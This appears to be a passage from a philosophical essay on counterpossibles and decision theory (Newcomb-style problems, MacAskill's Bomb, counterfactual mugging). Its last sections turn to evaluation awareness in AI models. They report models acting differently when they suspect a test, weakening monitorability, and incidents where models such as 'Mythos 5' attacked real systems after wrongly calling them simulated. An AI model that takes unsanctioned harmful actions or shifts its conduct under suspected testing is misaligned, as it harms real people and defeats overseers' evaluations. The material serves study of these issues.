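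The best case against Williamson comes from computability theory. The *validity problem* is to decide whether a sentence of standard logic is true purely because of its logical form. No algorithm solves it. None solves the halting problem either, or decides which statements of arithmetic are true. But theorists can still compare these problems. With correct answers to questions about validity, a machine could work out the answers about halting, but not the answers about arithmetic. Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, therefore counts the first of these statements as true and the second as false:

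- If an algorithm could decide validity, an algorithm could decide halting.
- If an algorithm could decide validity, an algorithm could decide arithmetical truth.

An algorithm is an abstract object that exists in every possible world or in none, so both statements suppose something impossible. If both were true, every unsolvable problem would reduce to every other, and the theory would have no differences between them to study.

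Perhaps the theorists are only supposing that someone hands them the answers about validity, which a god could do. Jenny accepts that this gives the right results but points out that Hartley Rogers's standard textbook uses the "given any method" statement to test technical definitions, so readers must understand the statement before the definitions. Jenny also considers imaginary machines that take a minute over their first step, half a minute over the second, and so on, completing infinitely many steps in two minutes. Such a machine could solve some pairs of problems that don't reduce to each other, so an account based on these machines would misclassify which problems reduce to which.

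Dohrn, in *The Counterpossibles of Science Versus the Science of Counterpossibles*, replies that the theorists need only their intuitions about such statements, which don't have to be true. They accept such a statement when a good argument leads from its "if" part to its "then" part without relying on whether the "if" part is possible. This test sorts the problems as Jenny wants even if both statements are strictly true. Dohrn also cites Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne's observation that none of Jenny's examples of *denied* statements comes from a mathematician's writings.

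Dohrn's reply is probably enough to protect Williamson, but it also suggests that an agent needs a good method of sorting counterpossibles more than it needs some of them to be false. Jenny has such a method for computability, because mathematicians have already worked out which unsolvable problems reduce to which. In the closest world where an algorithm decides validity, algorithms also decide whatever reduces to validity and nothing more. There is no comparable ordering for working out what else would be different if the always-both program took B alone. Soares and Fallenstein, who want a decision theory based on such suppositions, know of no adequate method and aren't sure that one exists.

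A machine can't safely ignore the impossibility of a supposition. According to Williamson, when a supposition implies both a statement and its denial, people accept whichever they derive first. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that does much the same. It has to find the best action for another agent, which can choose High, Med or Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, but always chooses Low. The program can prove that the agent doesn't choose Med, so it can also prove "if the agent chooses Med, the result is 3". If it considers Med before High, it recommends Med.

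### Agents whose choices are not determined

In the cases so far, an agent's structure has settled how it would respond. Some philosophers think free choices aren't settled this way. The sixteenth-century Jesuit Luis de Molina held that God nonetheless knows what every free creature would do in any circumstances, which theologians call *middle knowledge*. A favourite example came from the Bible, where David, in the town of Keilah, asks God whether Saul will come after him and whether the townspeople will hand him over. God answers yes to both, so David leaves, and neither thing happens. The forecast prevents the choice it describes, just as predicting that a hitchhiker would refuse to pay keeps him from ever facing that choice.

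Robert Adams asked in a 1977 article what could make it true that the townspeople would have handed David over if he had stayed. They never did it, so their act can't make it true. Their character and intentions can't either, if the townspeople are free in Molina's sense, because free people can act out of character. This problem is called the *grounding objection*. Francisco Suárez, another Jesuit, had proposed that possible people simply have the property that they would act in a certain way. Adams said he had no conception of such a property. Alvin Plantinga later replied that it was clearer to him that some statements about what free people would do could be true than that every truth needs something to ground it.

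Plantinga has a point, since it is hard to prove that all truths need grounds. But only a God who simply knows ungrounded truths could use them. Ordinary predictors read a face, as the driver does, or run a program, and neither method could reveal a fact that doesn't depend on anything about the agent.

Adams thought that God's answers might mean only that the townspeople would *probably* have handed David over. Their character and intentions can make that true, and the probability would be reason enough for David to leave. This was not enough for Molina's followers, who held that God knows for certain what would have happened.

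A fair coin that nobody tosses raises the same question without any theology. On Lewis's account, a world where it lands heads is as close to the actual world as one where it lands tails, so neither "it would have landed heads" nor "it would have landed tails" is true. Stalnaker's logic requires one of them to be true. Williamson objects that anyone who supposed a complete description of a world without the toss would then have to be certain of one result, which would be unreasonable for a fair coin.

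A predictor can manage with probabilities. Suppose an agent that sees B full has a 70% chance of taking B alone, and that it always takes both when B is empty. The predictor simulates it once on a full box, with a fresh random draw, and fills B if the simulation takes B alone. The agent's average winnings are

0.7 × ($1,000,000 + 0.3 × $1,000) + 0.3 × $1,000 = $700,510.

In games where the real agent finds B empty, the calculation doesn't include what the agent would have done if B had been full. The simulation's response is an actual event, but for the real agent there is only the 70% chance.

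But this rules out a perfect predictor in the transparent problem. In Newcomb's original problem, every forecast is about a choice that the agent goes on to make, so even a guesser could be right every time by luck. When a predictor leaves a transparent box empty, it has forecast how the agent would respond to a full one. The agent never makes that response, so if only its probability is fixed, no fact could make the forecast correct.

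## Whether to choose as if the observation were real

With a perfect predictor, an agent never meets a situation that its own response would prevent. If the predictor occasionally errs, the agent sometimes does meet one, and the views then recommend different acts. William MacAskill's first objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* uses such a case, called Bomb.

An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left holds a live bomb, and taking Left means burning slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to predict its choice. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted the agent would take Right, and put nothing there if she predicted it would take Left. Her predictions fail once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and therefore planted the bomb. The agent has a happy life. It is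 the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor, so it has no reputation to protect.

Functional decision theory recommends Left in Bomb, MacAskill's example. According to *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a 2025 defence of the theory, much of the criticism centres on recommendations, such as this one, that MacAskill called implausible.

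### What each policy costs

MacAskill doesn't say whether the simulated agent saw a bomb, and a commenter under the post pointed out that this matters. If it saw an empty Left box, it would take Left, as anyone would, because Left is free. The predictor would therefore nearly always forecast Left and plant no bomb. An agent that sees a bomb anyway is facing one of the predictor's errors, which occur once in a trillion trillion predictions, and its response affects only that case. Updateless decision theory therefore recommends Right, as the other theories do.

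The theories disagree only if the simulated agent saw a bomb. The agent will take Left if Left is empty, so its policy depends only on what it would do if it saw a bomb. Let V be the dollar value the agent puts on its life.

| On seeing a bomb | If the forecast is correct | If the forecast is wrong | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | Left is empty, and the agent pays nothing | Left holds a bomb, and the agent dies | V ÷ 10^24 |
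| Go right | Left holds a bomb, and the agent pays $100 | Left is empty, and the agent pays nothing | almost exactly $100 |

The costs are equal when V, the value of the agent's life, is about $10^26, roughly what the world would produce in a trillion years at its present rate. For a life worth $10 million, going left costs $10^-17 on average. Said Achmiz asked why anyone would put a finite value on their own life. But people take a far greater risk than one in a trillion trillion when they cross a road for less than $100. If death had an infinite cost, every act that carried any risk of it would be equally bad.

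An agent that takes the bomb as real compares only two losses, V for Left and $100 for Right, so it takes Right unless its life is worth less than $100. Causal and evidential decision theory give the same verdict. MacAskill derives it from the principle of *Guaranteed Payoffs*, on which an agent that is certain of the state of the world and of what each act would bring should take the act with the highest payoff. MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory has to respect this principle, and functional decision theory violates it.

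Nearly everyone who sees the bomb takes Right. If half of all agents would go left and half would go right, then among those who see a bomb, the ones who go right outnumber the ones who go left by about a trillion trillion to one. An undecided agent that sees the bomb therefore has excellent evidence that it will pay $100, though this doesn't settle whether it should.

### Disagreement about the story

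Some of the argument under *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* was about whether the scene in MacAskill's story is real. Vladimir Nesov wrote that, depending on the agent's policy, the scene is "almost completely not real, a figment of predictor's imagination". If the agent would go left, the predictor imagines it facing a bomb, forecasts Left, and plants no bomb. Nesov thought most readers assume the scene is real, so the two sides were answering different problems. Achmiz asked what the thought experiment could be about if the scene weren't real, and kept pointing out that the agent is looking at a bomb.

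Achmiz is right that the text puts a bomb in the box. But Achmiz also said that the story stipulates a mistaken forecast, and it doesn't, because the predictor was wrong only if the agent takes Left.

A few defenders denied that the bomb was there. One told Achmiz that if the agent takes Left, the bomb will never have been there. That changes the story, since in MacAskill's version anyone who takes Left burns. Heighn, who wrote the defence, sometimes said the same thing, but also gave a better answer, which was that an agent who takes Left burns in one course of events and lives without paying in all the others. Here Heighn accepts that the bomb is real, and the disagreement is about how much that one course of events should count.

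Nesov's diagnosis explains why people misunderstood each other, but the theories would still disagree if everyone read the story the same way. If MacAskill had added that the agent knows it isn't a simulation and knows the bomb will explode, functional decision theory would still recommend Left. It likewise recommends leaving $1,000 behind when the agent is certain that the transparent box is full.

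Achmiz also replied that the agent should trust its sight of the bomb and doubt the predictor. The agent has only been told about the predictor's record, and an error rate of one in a trillion trillion is an outlandish claim. An agent that would go left but sees a bomb should doubt that claim before it doubts its own eyes.

Suppose an agent that would go left starts out giving a one-in-a-billion chance that the claim is false and the predictor really errs 1% of the time. The probability of a false claim and a bomb is then 10^-11, while the probability of a true claim and a bomb is about 10^-24. Once the agent sees the bomb, it should think the claim is about ten trillion times more likely to be false than true.

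That much doubt doesn't change the best policy. With an overall error rate of 10^-11, going left costs someone who values their life at $10 million a hundredth of a cent on average. But if the initial doubt is one in a thousand, the overall error rate is one in 100,000, and going left costs about $100, the same as going right. Anyone more sceptical than that should go right even by the advance calculation. Most people surely would be more sceptical in real life, and another commenter said that no evidence could convince them of such a low error rate. This is a good reason to go right if the case ever came up, but it depends on rejecting one of MacAskill's stipulations, so it doesn't answer the problem as stated.

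### Judging a choice before or after looking

The remaining disagreement is about which probabilities to use. Abram Demski defended judging a choice by the *prior* probabilities, those that hold before the agent sees anything. In a reply under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he compared the left-goer who meets a bomb to a gambler who loses a bet with trillion-trillion-to-one odds in their favor. On this view, the loss doesn't show that the bet was a bad one. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* quotes a similar comparison by a commenter called Vaniver, that people aren't fools for boarding a plane that later crashes.

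Achmiz agreed that if the agent had to choose before looking in the boxes, Left would be a sensible gamble, much safer than crossing the street. But in Bomb the agent looks first, like a passenger who learns at the gate that the plane will crash and can still walk away.

This is a good objection to the comparison, but the plane and the box also differ in what causes the danger. The predictor plants the bomb because the agent is the sort that would walk away from it, whereas being the sort of person who walks away from doomed planes doesn't cause planes to crash. Achmiz suggested following functional decision theory except when there is a bomb in Left, but this is the same as the policy of going right, which costs $100 nearly every time.

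MacAskill argued that judging by the prior gives silly results in ordinary life. Suppose someone initially expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tastes both and prefers hummus. MacAskill says that someone judging by the prior should still choose avocado. Demski replied that the prior should be used to compare policies. If the prior chance of preferring avocado was 60%, the policy "always avocado" gets the preferred sandwich 60% of the time, and "whichever I turn out to prefer" gets it every time. Someone who judges by the prior will therefore choose hummus after finding that they prefer it. Demski is right. As with the balls in Dai's urn, the response to one observation affects nothing in the other cases, so the two methods lead to the same choice.

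Demski also thinks that a decision problem should specify a reliable way of putting agents into it. To get one agent who chooses Left in front of a bomb, an experimenter would have to test about a trillion trillion such agents, and almost all the others would survive and keep their $100. If there were no predictor, and Left simply killed the agent while Right cost $100, functional decision theory would recommend Right too.

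MacAskill can accept all of these calculations, because he judges acts and dispositions separately. On his preferred view, causal decision theory can be used to judge both what sort of agent it is best to be and which act is best, and the best sort of agent sometimes performs an act that isn't the best one. It may be best to be disposed to take Left, if one can acquire the disposition before the forecast, and still best to take Right when the bomb is there. Demski, however, holds that following the best policy should mean taking the best actions. Comparing payoffs can't settle this disagreement, because both sides agree on them.

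Parfit's hitchhiker is a useful test of consistency. Achmiz would pay the driver. But a traveller who is already at the cash machine is certain to be $1,000 better off by refusing, so under Guaranteed Payoffs he should refuse. Anyone who would pay the driver and take Right in Bomb needs some other principle. Achmiz's is that the traveller has received his life for a small price, while the agent in Bomb would give up its life and get nothing. This difference is real, because the traveller who pays is the person the driver rescued, whereas the savings from going left all go to left-goers who never see a bomb.

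### A prize on the other side of the coin

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) had already separated cost from benefit in this way, with only money at stake. In this original version, Omega, who never lies, tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails. Paying is worth $4,950 more than refusing on average when judged before the toss, but it loses $100 when judged afterward.

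Nesov removes the usual reasons for paying. The agent hears of the deal only after the coin toss, so it couldn't have committed to paying in advance, and it will never meet Omega again. Nesov adds in a postscript that the coin is deterministic and lands tails in practically every branch of reality, even if there are many parallel worlds. Hardly any counterpart of the agent sees heads, so the agent can't justify paying as a way to benefit one.

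Chris Leong pointed out a difference between this case and Newcomb's problem. Someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem finds that they were the kind of agent the predictor rewards, and they get the million. But someone whom Omega asks for $100 would rather find that they were the kind of agent that refuses. They therefore need a further argument for acting as they would have wanted to commit to acting, because they never made the commitment and following it now would only cost them money.

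One commenter offered a more familiar version. A company sells $100 lottery tickets with a $10,000 prize, and only two tickets are left, one of which must win. You are not home, so a neighbour buys one for you. It loses, and the neighbour asks for the $100. Many people would feel that they owe it. But as others replied, the neighbour did you a favour and will still be your neighbour afterwards, so the feeling may have little to do with the ticket's value.

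An agent that judges by the prior must also decide which prior to use. A commenter imagined No-mega, a predictor that gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega. Suppose the agent has probability p of meeting No-mega and otherwise meets Omega. Before the agent meets either, paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so refusing is better if p is above about 33%. An agent that uses these odds must keep using them even when it can see that it has met Omega and not No-mega. Similarly, if Omega used the first digit of pi instead of a coin, an agent that had always known the digit would have no reason to pay. How much an agent should pretend not to know is partly a matter of choice, which is a weakness in the advance calculation.

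### An offer that pays on either side

Leong and another LessWrong user, cousin_it, independently thought of a symmetrical version. Omega tosses a coin, announces the result and asks for $100 either way. It pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | Result if heads | Result if tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
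| Pay only after heads | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay only after tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that sees heads may reason that its response to tails is a separate decision and that refusing saves $100. It would reason the same way after tails, so it gets nothing whichever way the coin lands. An agent that always pays does better in both cases. In the original mugging, by contrast, someone who refuses after tails can say that refusing was better given how the coin landed.

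Leong took this to show that agents should evaluate whole policies. A commenter objected that it doesn't show that anyone should pay in the original case. An agent that knows it reasons the same way after heads as after tails can treat its payment as determining what it would have done if the coin had landed the other way, and therefore as bringing in $10,000 of real money. It doesn't need to care about events that didn't occur. In the original mugging, paying the $100 brings in no real money.

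Leong largely conceded the point and suggested breaking the symmetry by asking for $200 after tails. An agent that always paid would then net $9,900 after heads and $9,800 after tails, and it couldn't just assume that it would respond to both requests alike. This weakens the objection only slightly, because most agents who would pay $100 to get $10,000 would also pay $200. The symmetrical version refutes the rule that an agent should ignore its responses to anything it knows didn't happen, but it leaves open whether an agent should pay when the only benefit would have come from events that didn't happen.

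### Keeping a card hidden

These cases all rely on extraordinary predictors, but a card game in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) needs only an opponent who understands how the other player thinks. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that it is High. Alice loses p² dollars. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is Low and (1 − p)² if it is High, so he does best by stating his true belief. They play once. Bob is in another room and can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out her strategy.

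Alice draws a Low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing, which is the best possible result. But if she always shows Low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is High, so a High card costs her $1. Her average loss is then 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob always says ½, and she loses 25 cents whatever she draws.

Demski and Garrabrant say this game is equivalent to counterfactual mugging. When Alice holds a Low card, she pays 25 cents to avoid losing an extra 75 cents in a deal that didn't happen. Someone makes the same kind of sacrifice when they refuse to answer a question even though the true answer is harmless, so that their silence won't give them away on other occasions.

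Bob doesn't even have to be especially perceptive. Suppose he works out Alice's strategy with probability k, and otherwise assumes that a hidden card tells him nothing and says ½. Showing only Low cards then costs Alice, on average,

½ × [k × $1 + (1 − k) × $0.25] = $0.125 + $0.375k

which is more than 25 cents whenever k is above one third. If Bob never works out her strategy, she should show Low cards, at an average cost of 12.5 cents.

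The game shows that the structure of counterfactual mugging doesn't depend on anything exotic, but it doesn't show that Alice is irrational if she sees her Low card, remembers that they will never play again, and reveals it. Demski and Garrabrant also note that updateless decision theory, which would have her hide the card, makes sense only if the agent's earlier self could foresee every situation. Real agents keep thinking of new possibilities.

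### Where doubt changes the choice

Alice has no reason to doubt her card. But in the other cases, if the predictor works by simulation, a causal decision theorist may wonder whether it is being simulated.

In counterfactual mugging, suppose Omega simulates the agent hearing "tails" whenever the coin lands heads. The agent that hears "tails" is then real if the coin landed tails and simulated if it landed heads, so it should think the two equally likely. If it cares about the real agent's money, the expected value of paying is ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, the same as before the toss. The same calculation favours paying in Leong's version.

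In Bomb, doubt about whether the observation is real doesn't settle which choice to make, because an agent has no reason to abandon the one it already expects to make. If it expects to go left, its simulation always sees a bomb, but the real agent sees one only once in a trillion trillion times. An agent that sees a bomb is therefore almost certainly the simulation, and by taking Left it saves the real agent $100. If it expects to go right, the simulation and the real agent both see a bomb, so it is equally likely to be either. If its life is worth $10 million, switching to Left would gain $50 on average from the chance that it is the simulation and lose about $5 million from the chance that it is real.

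As in Newcomb's problem, doubting whether the observation is real doesn't help an agent that cares only about itself. It should choose as though the observation were real, and so take Right. One commenter objected that a selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening their eyes, and the reply was that the person hadn't made that commitment. Updateless decision theory can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking any person in them as "me".

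| Case | Causal reasoning, no doubt about reality | Causal reasoning by an agent that may be simulated and cares about the real one | Best policy in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | Right | Left or Right, whichever it expects to take | Left |
| Counterfactual mugging | refuse | pay | pay |
| Leong's version | refuse | pay | pay |
| Card game, Low card | show it | show it, since Bob runs no simulation | hide it |

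An agent can reach every verdict in the last column without doubting what it observes. It can be certain that the bomb is live, that the coin landed tails or that the card is Low, and still follow the policy that was best in advance. Only the causal reasoner needs the doubt, and that doubt disappears if Omega predicts people by reading their faces. The causal reasoner then goes back to refusing to pay, while someone who follows the best advance policy still pays.

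## Whether people and AI models can tell in practice

An observer's ability to tell real observations from false ones partly determines how seriously it should take the possibility that it is being simulated. Psychologists have studied a similar ability in people since 1910. AI developers and governments now measure it in language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants.

### Faint pictures on a wall

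In 1910, the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects at a spot on a wall. Without telling them, she projected pictures of the same objects onto that spot, and none of them noticed. Perky recorded the remark "if I hadn't known I was imagining, I would have thought it real," as Dijkstra and Fleming (2023) recount in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*. Her participants took something real for imaginary, which is the opposite of the mistake an agent looking at a full box B has to worry about.

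The experiment is hard to repeat many times on the same person, because people who know that a real picture might appear start looking for one. Dijkstra and Fleming avoided this by recruiting hundreds of people online and asking each only once. Each participant watched flickering visual noise and tried ten times to imagine a striped patch tilted to the left or right, rating each attempt from 1 (not vivid at all) to 5 (as vivid as real seeing). On the tenth attempt, a real patch slowly appeared until it was barely visible. For some people it had the tilt they were imagining, and for the others it was at right angles to the imagined patch. Participants then said whether there had really been a patch on the screen.

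The results cover 272 people, after the researchers excluded some participants, including those who did badly at telling the two tilts apart in a later check. Among people imagining the same tilt as the patch, 41% said the patch was real, compared with 25% of the rest. Most people in both groups therefore missed a real patch, as Perky's participants had missed her pictures. However, Perky's result suggests that the brain discounts a sight that matches what the person is trying to imagine. That would make people imagining the same tilt less likely to call the patch real, but they were more likely to do so.

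Dijkstra and Fleming think that imagined and real signals add together, and that people judge something to be real when the total passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2.5, someone's imagery has a strength of 2, and the faint patch adds 1. The imagery alone seems imaginary, but with the patch the total is 3, so the patch seems real. Someone whose imagery reaches 3 without the patch should think there is one even when the screen shows only noise. The researchers tested this on another 339 people by showing them no patch, and 40 of them (12%) said there had been one. Those 40 rated their imagery on that attempt at an average of 2.8, compared with 2.3 for the others.

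Perky may have found the opposite effect because she tested too few people. Dijkstra and Fleming also suggest that the reality threshold changes with what people expect. Few people in 1910 would have suspected a hidden projector, so Perky's participants may have needed a much stronger signal before they called anything real.

The evidence from the brain is weaker. Dijkstra and Fleming reanalysed scans of 35 people who had rated how clearly they saw briefly flashed pictures and how vividly they imagined others. Activity in the same three regions, two in the frontal lobe and one in the insula, tracked both ratings. A program trained on the scans from one task to tell high ratings from low ones was right 52% or 53% of the time on the other task, where guessing would give 50%. This fits the idea that seeing and imagining share a single scale of strength, but nobody had to judge whether a picture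 was real.

David Hume had proposed in 1739 that vivid appearances seem real and fainter ones imaginary. Thomas Reid thought it nonsensical to make sensation and imagination differ only in degree. *Imagery*, a 2026 review, adds that vividness can't be the only criterion, because people can vividly imagine impossible objects and can often move an image around at will. Still, the experiments suggest that Hume was partly right about how people judge, and this counts against the claim that real perception carries its own mark. Strength is usually a good sign that something is real, but imagery can have it too. Nor does being sure seem to help, as the title of a follow-up by Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) puts it: *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*. (Disjunctivists can accept all this, since they never claimed that people can always tell seeing from seeming to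 see.)

These patches were barely visible, so the results give no reason to doubt that a hand held up in daylight is real. The results also concern images that people produce themselves. A predictor that feeds an agent a description of a full box supplies it from outside and can do so at any strength, so an agent that judged reality by a strength threshold would accept the description as real.

### Suspecting a test

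Testers routinely give AI models invented situations, such as a computer network to break into. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers can count how often a model mentions a possible test in the reasoning it writes before acting, check whether it identifies tests correctly, or look for signs of suspicion in its internal activity.

These methods can give very different results. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* quotes findings from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time but said it thought it was being tested in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%. The newer model was better at recognising tests, but counting only the models' remarks would have suggested it was worse.

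In a November 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported evaluation awareness rates of 1–2% for an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and 20.6% for an experimental one. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening in the models it tested before release. Such monitoring relies partly on the reasoning a model writes, and so does any count of how often models voice suspicion that they are being tested.

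Anthropic's own figure for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is 43%, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. It counts only transcripts in which the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped something it chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. The figure is the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more.

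None of these figures measures how well a model can tell tests from real use. They all come from tests, so a model that assumed everything was a test would score 100%.

### When the situation is real

To measure how often a model mistakes real use for a test, researchers need cases of real use as well as tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that includes both. They tested whether six models from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, respect warnings, then looked for comparable situations in anonymised records of people using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The models' reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, depending on the model, and mistakenly did so in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. Even the lowest rate in tests is more than twice the highest rate in real use,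 so all six models could tell the two apart to some extent.

Models suspect a test far less often in everyday use. The LessWrong post *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* quotes a check of ordinary traffic for *metagaming*, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the story of the task. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of recent Codex conversations inside the company and 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies to the public. Although metagaming covers more than suspecting a test, these rates are over a hundred times lower than the lowest rate in Hsu and Arnesen's real cases. This is probably partly because Hsu and Arnesen picked real cases that resembled their test, while most conversations contain nothing suspicious. The check may also have missed some metagaming, since it counted only cases that a reviewer confirmed by hand.

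A model that recognises a test may still misunderstand it. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Models passed 61.3% of the time when they worked out that the test was about warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought the aim was to see whether they would resist malicious instructions.

Models have also caused harm by mistaking real use for a test. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its models were supposed to attack a fictional target. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. One research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was a complete replica. The model later realised its mistake and stopped. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious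 package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. That model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic first said that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later withdrew this claim as too strong to base on what the models had written. When its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs one at a time, without the rest of the task, the copies were much more likely to interpret the outputs as signs of a real system. The model could apparently recognise the evidence, but interpreted it differently when it had a task to finish.

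AISI had a similar incident in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined why it called the project's maintainer simulated. One of its reasons was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. It often inferred from this file that the maintainer was also an AI, but people who use such assistants keep these files too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

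Järviniemi and colleagues then reconstructed the incident and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. As they added more, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. It still attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16. The reconstruction was itself a simulation, so a model that concluded this without saying so would have been right. The attacks are therefore hard to interpret, but a model's answer to "Is this real?" can clearly be a poor guide to what it will do.

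### How common the tests are

Even with a good detector, the chance that a flagged input is a test depends on how common tests are. Suppose a model correctly flags 80% of tests and wrongly flags 5% of real cases. Both numbers fall within the ranges that Hsu and Arnesen found, though perhaps for different models. Given 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are tests, the model would flag 80 of the 100 tests and 495 of the 9,900 real cases. Only 80 of the 575 flagged inputs would be tests, so a flagged input would have about a 14% chance of being one.

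| Share of inputs that are tests | Chance that a flagged input is a test | Chance that an unflagged input is a test |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.9% | 95% |
| 50% | 94% | 17% |
| 10% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.02% |

The model is equally good at spotting tests in every row. By Bayes's rule, a flag multiplies the odds of a test by 80/5, or 16, and the absence of a flag multiplies them by 20/95, or about 0.2. Before release, when developers are trying a model out, nearly everything it sees may be a test. If so, it should conclude that it is probably being tested even if nothing looks suspicious. After release, it should usually conclude that the situation is real, even if it sees the same suspicious detail as it did before release.

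The relevant share is the share of simulations among inputs like the one the model is looking at. Nearly all requests to break into a fictional network are exercises, so Mythos 5 had good reason to start out thinking that it was in one. Suppose it began with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, then found two independent clues, each 20 times more likely to appear on the real internet than in a simulation. The odds would become 99 to 400, or about a 20% chance of a simulation. Finding a file of instructions for an AI assistant should not change the odds if such a file is equally likely in both settings.

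Whether a small doubt matters depends on the stakes. In Newcomb's problem, the break-even chance of being the simulation was 1 in 1,001. If 1% of the inputs were a predictor's simulations, even an unflagged input would have about twice that chance. When the danger is to other people, a small chance that they are real can be enough reason to stop. In its published guidance for Claude, Anthropic says that a model that suspects a test should still "behave as if the consequences may be real."

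### From crude fakes to exact copies

People and models are both good at noticing fakes that differ enough from the real thing. In *UnReal?*, a virtual reality study, people rated how real a scene felt as the researchers distorted it. For one kind of distortion, the average rating fell from 75 with no distortion to under 10 with the most. Models also notice smaller differences as they improve. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that newer models are better at spotting synthetic data, inconsistent responses from simulated tools, and obstacles that look designed to test them, so the next generation may easily identify a setting that seemed realistic to the last. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results.

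A model can detect a simulation only if it differs in some way from the real thing, so even a very clever model can't detect an exact copy. If a model flags 5% of real cases as simulated, it will also flag 5% of exact copies of them. A flag therefore multiplies the odds that a case is simulated by 1, which leaves them unchanged.

A detector can score well even if it can't distinguish exact copies from real cases. Suppose 100 inputs consist of 90 crude fakes, five exact copies and five real cases. A detector that flags every crude fake and nothing else catches 90 of the 95 fakes, or about 95%. But half of the ten inputs it lets through are copies, and nothing in the inputs would let the model tell which.

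OpenAI already gives models near-exact copies of real inputs. It takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has other models continue them. Before its first reply, each of these models has received almost the same text as the model that answered the real user. Signs that the situation is simulated tend to appear later, when the model uses a tool and another program has to make up the tool's response. A ten-hour coding task gives a model many chances to notice an inconsistency in these responses. The predictor in the transparent Newcomb problem has an easier job because it needs only one reply to one description of a full box. It can also copy that description exactly, even if there are theoretical objections to indistinguishable simulations of people.
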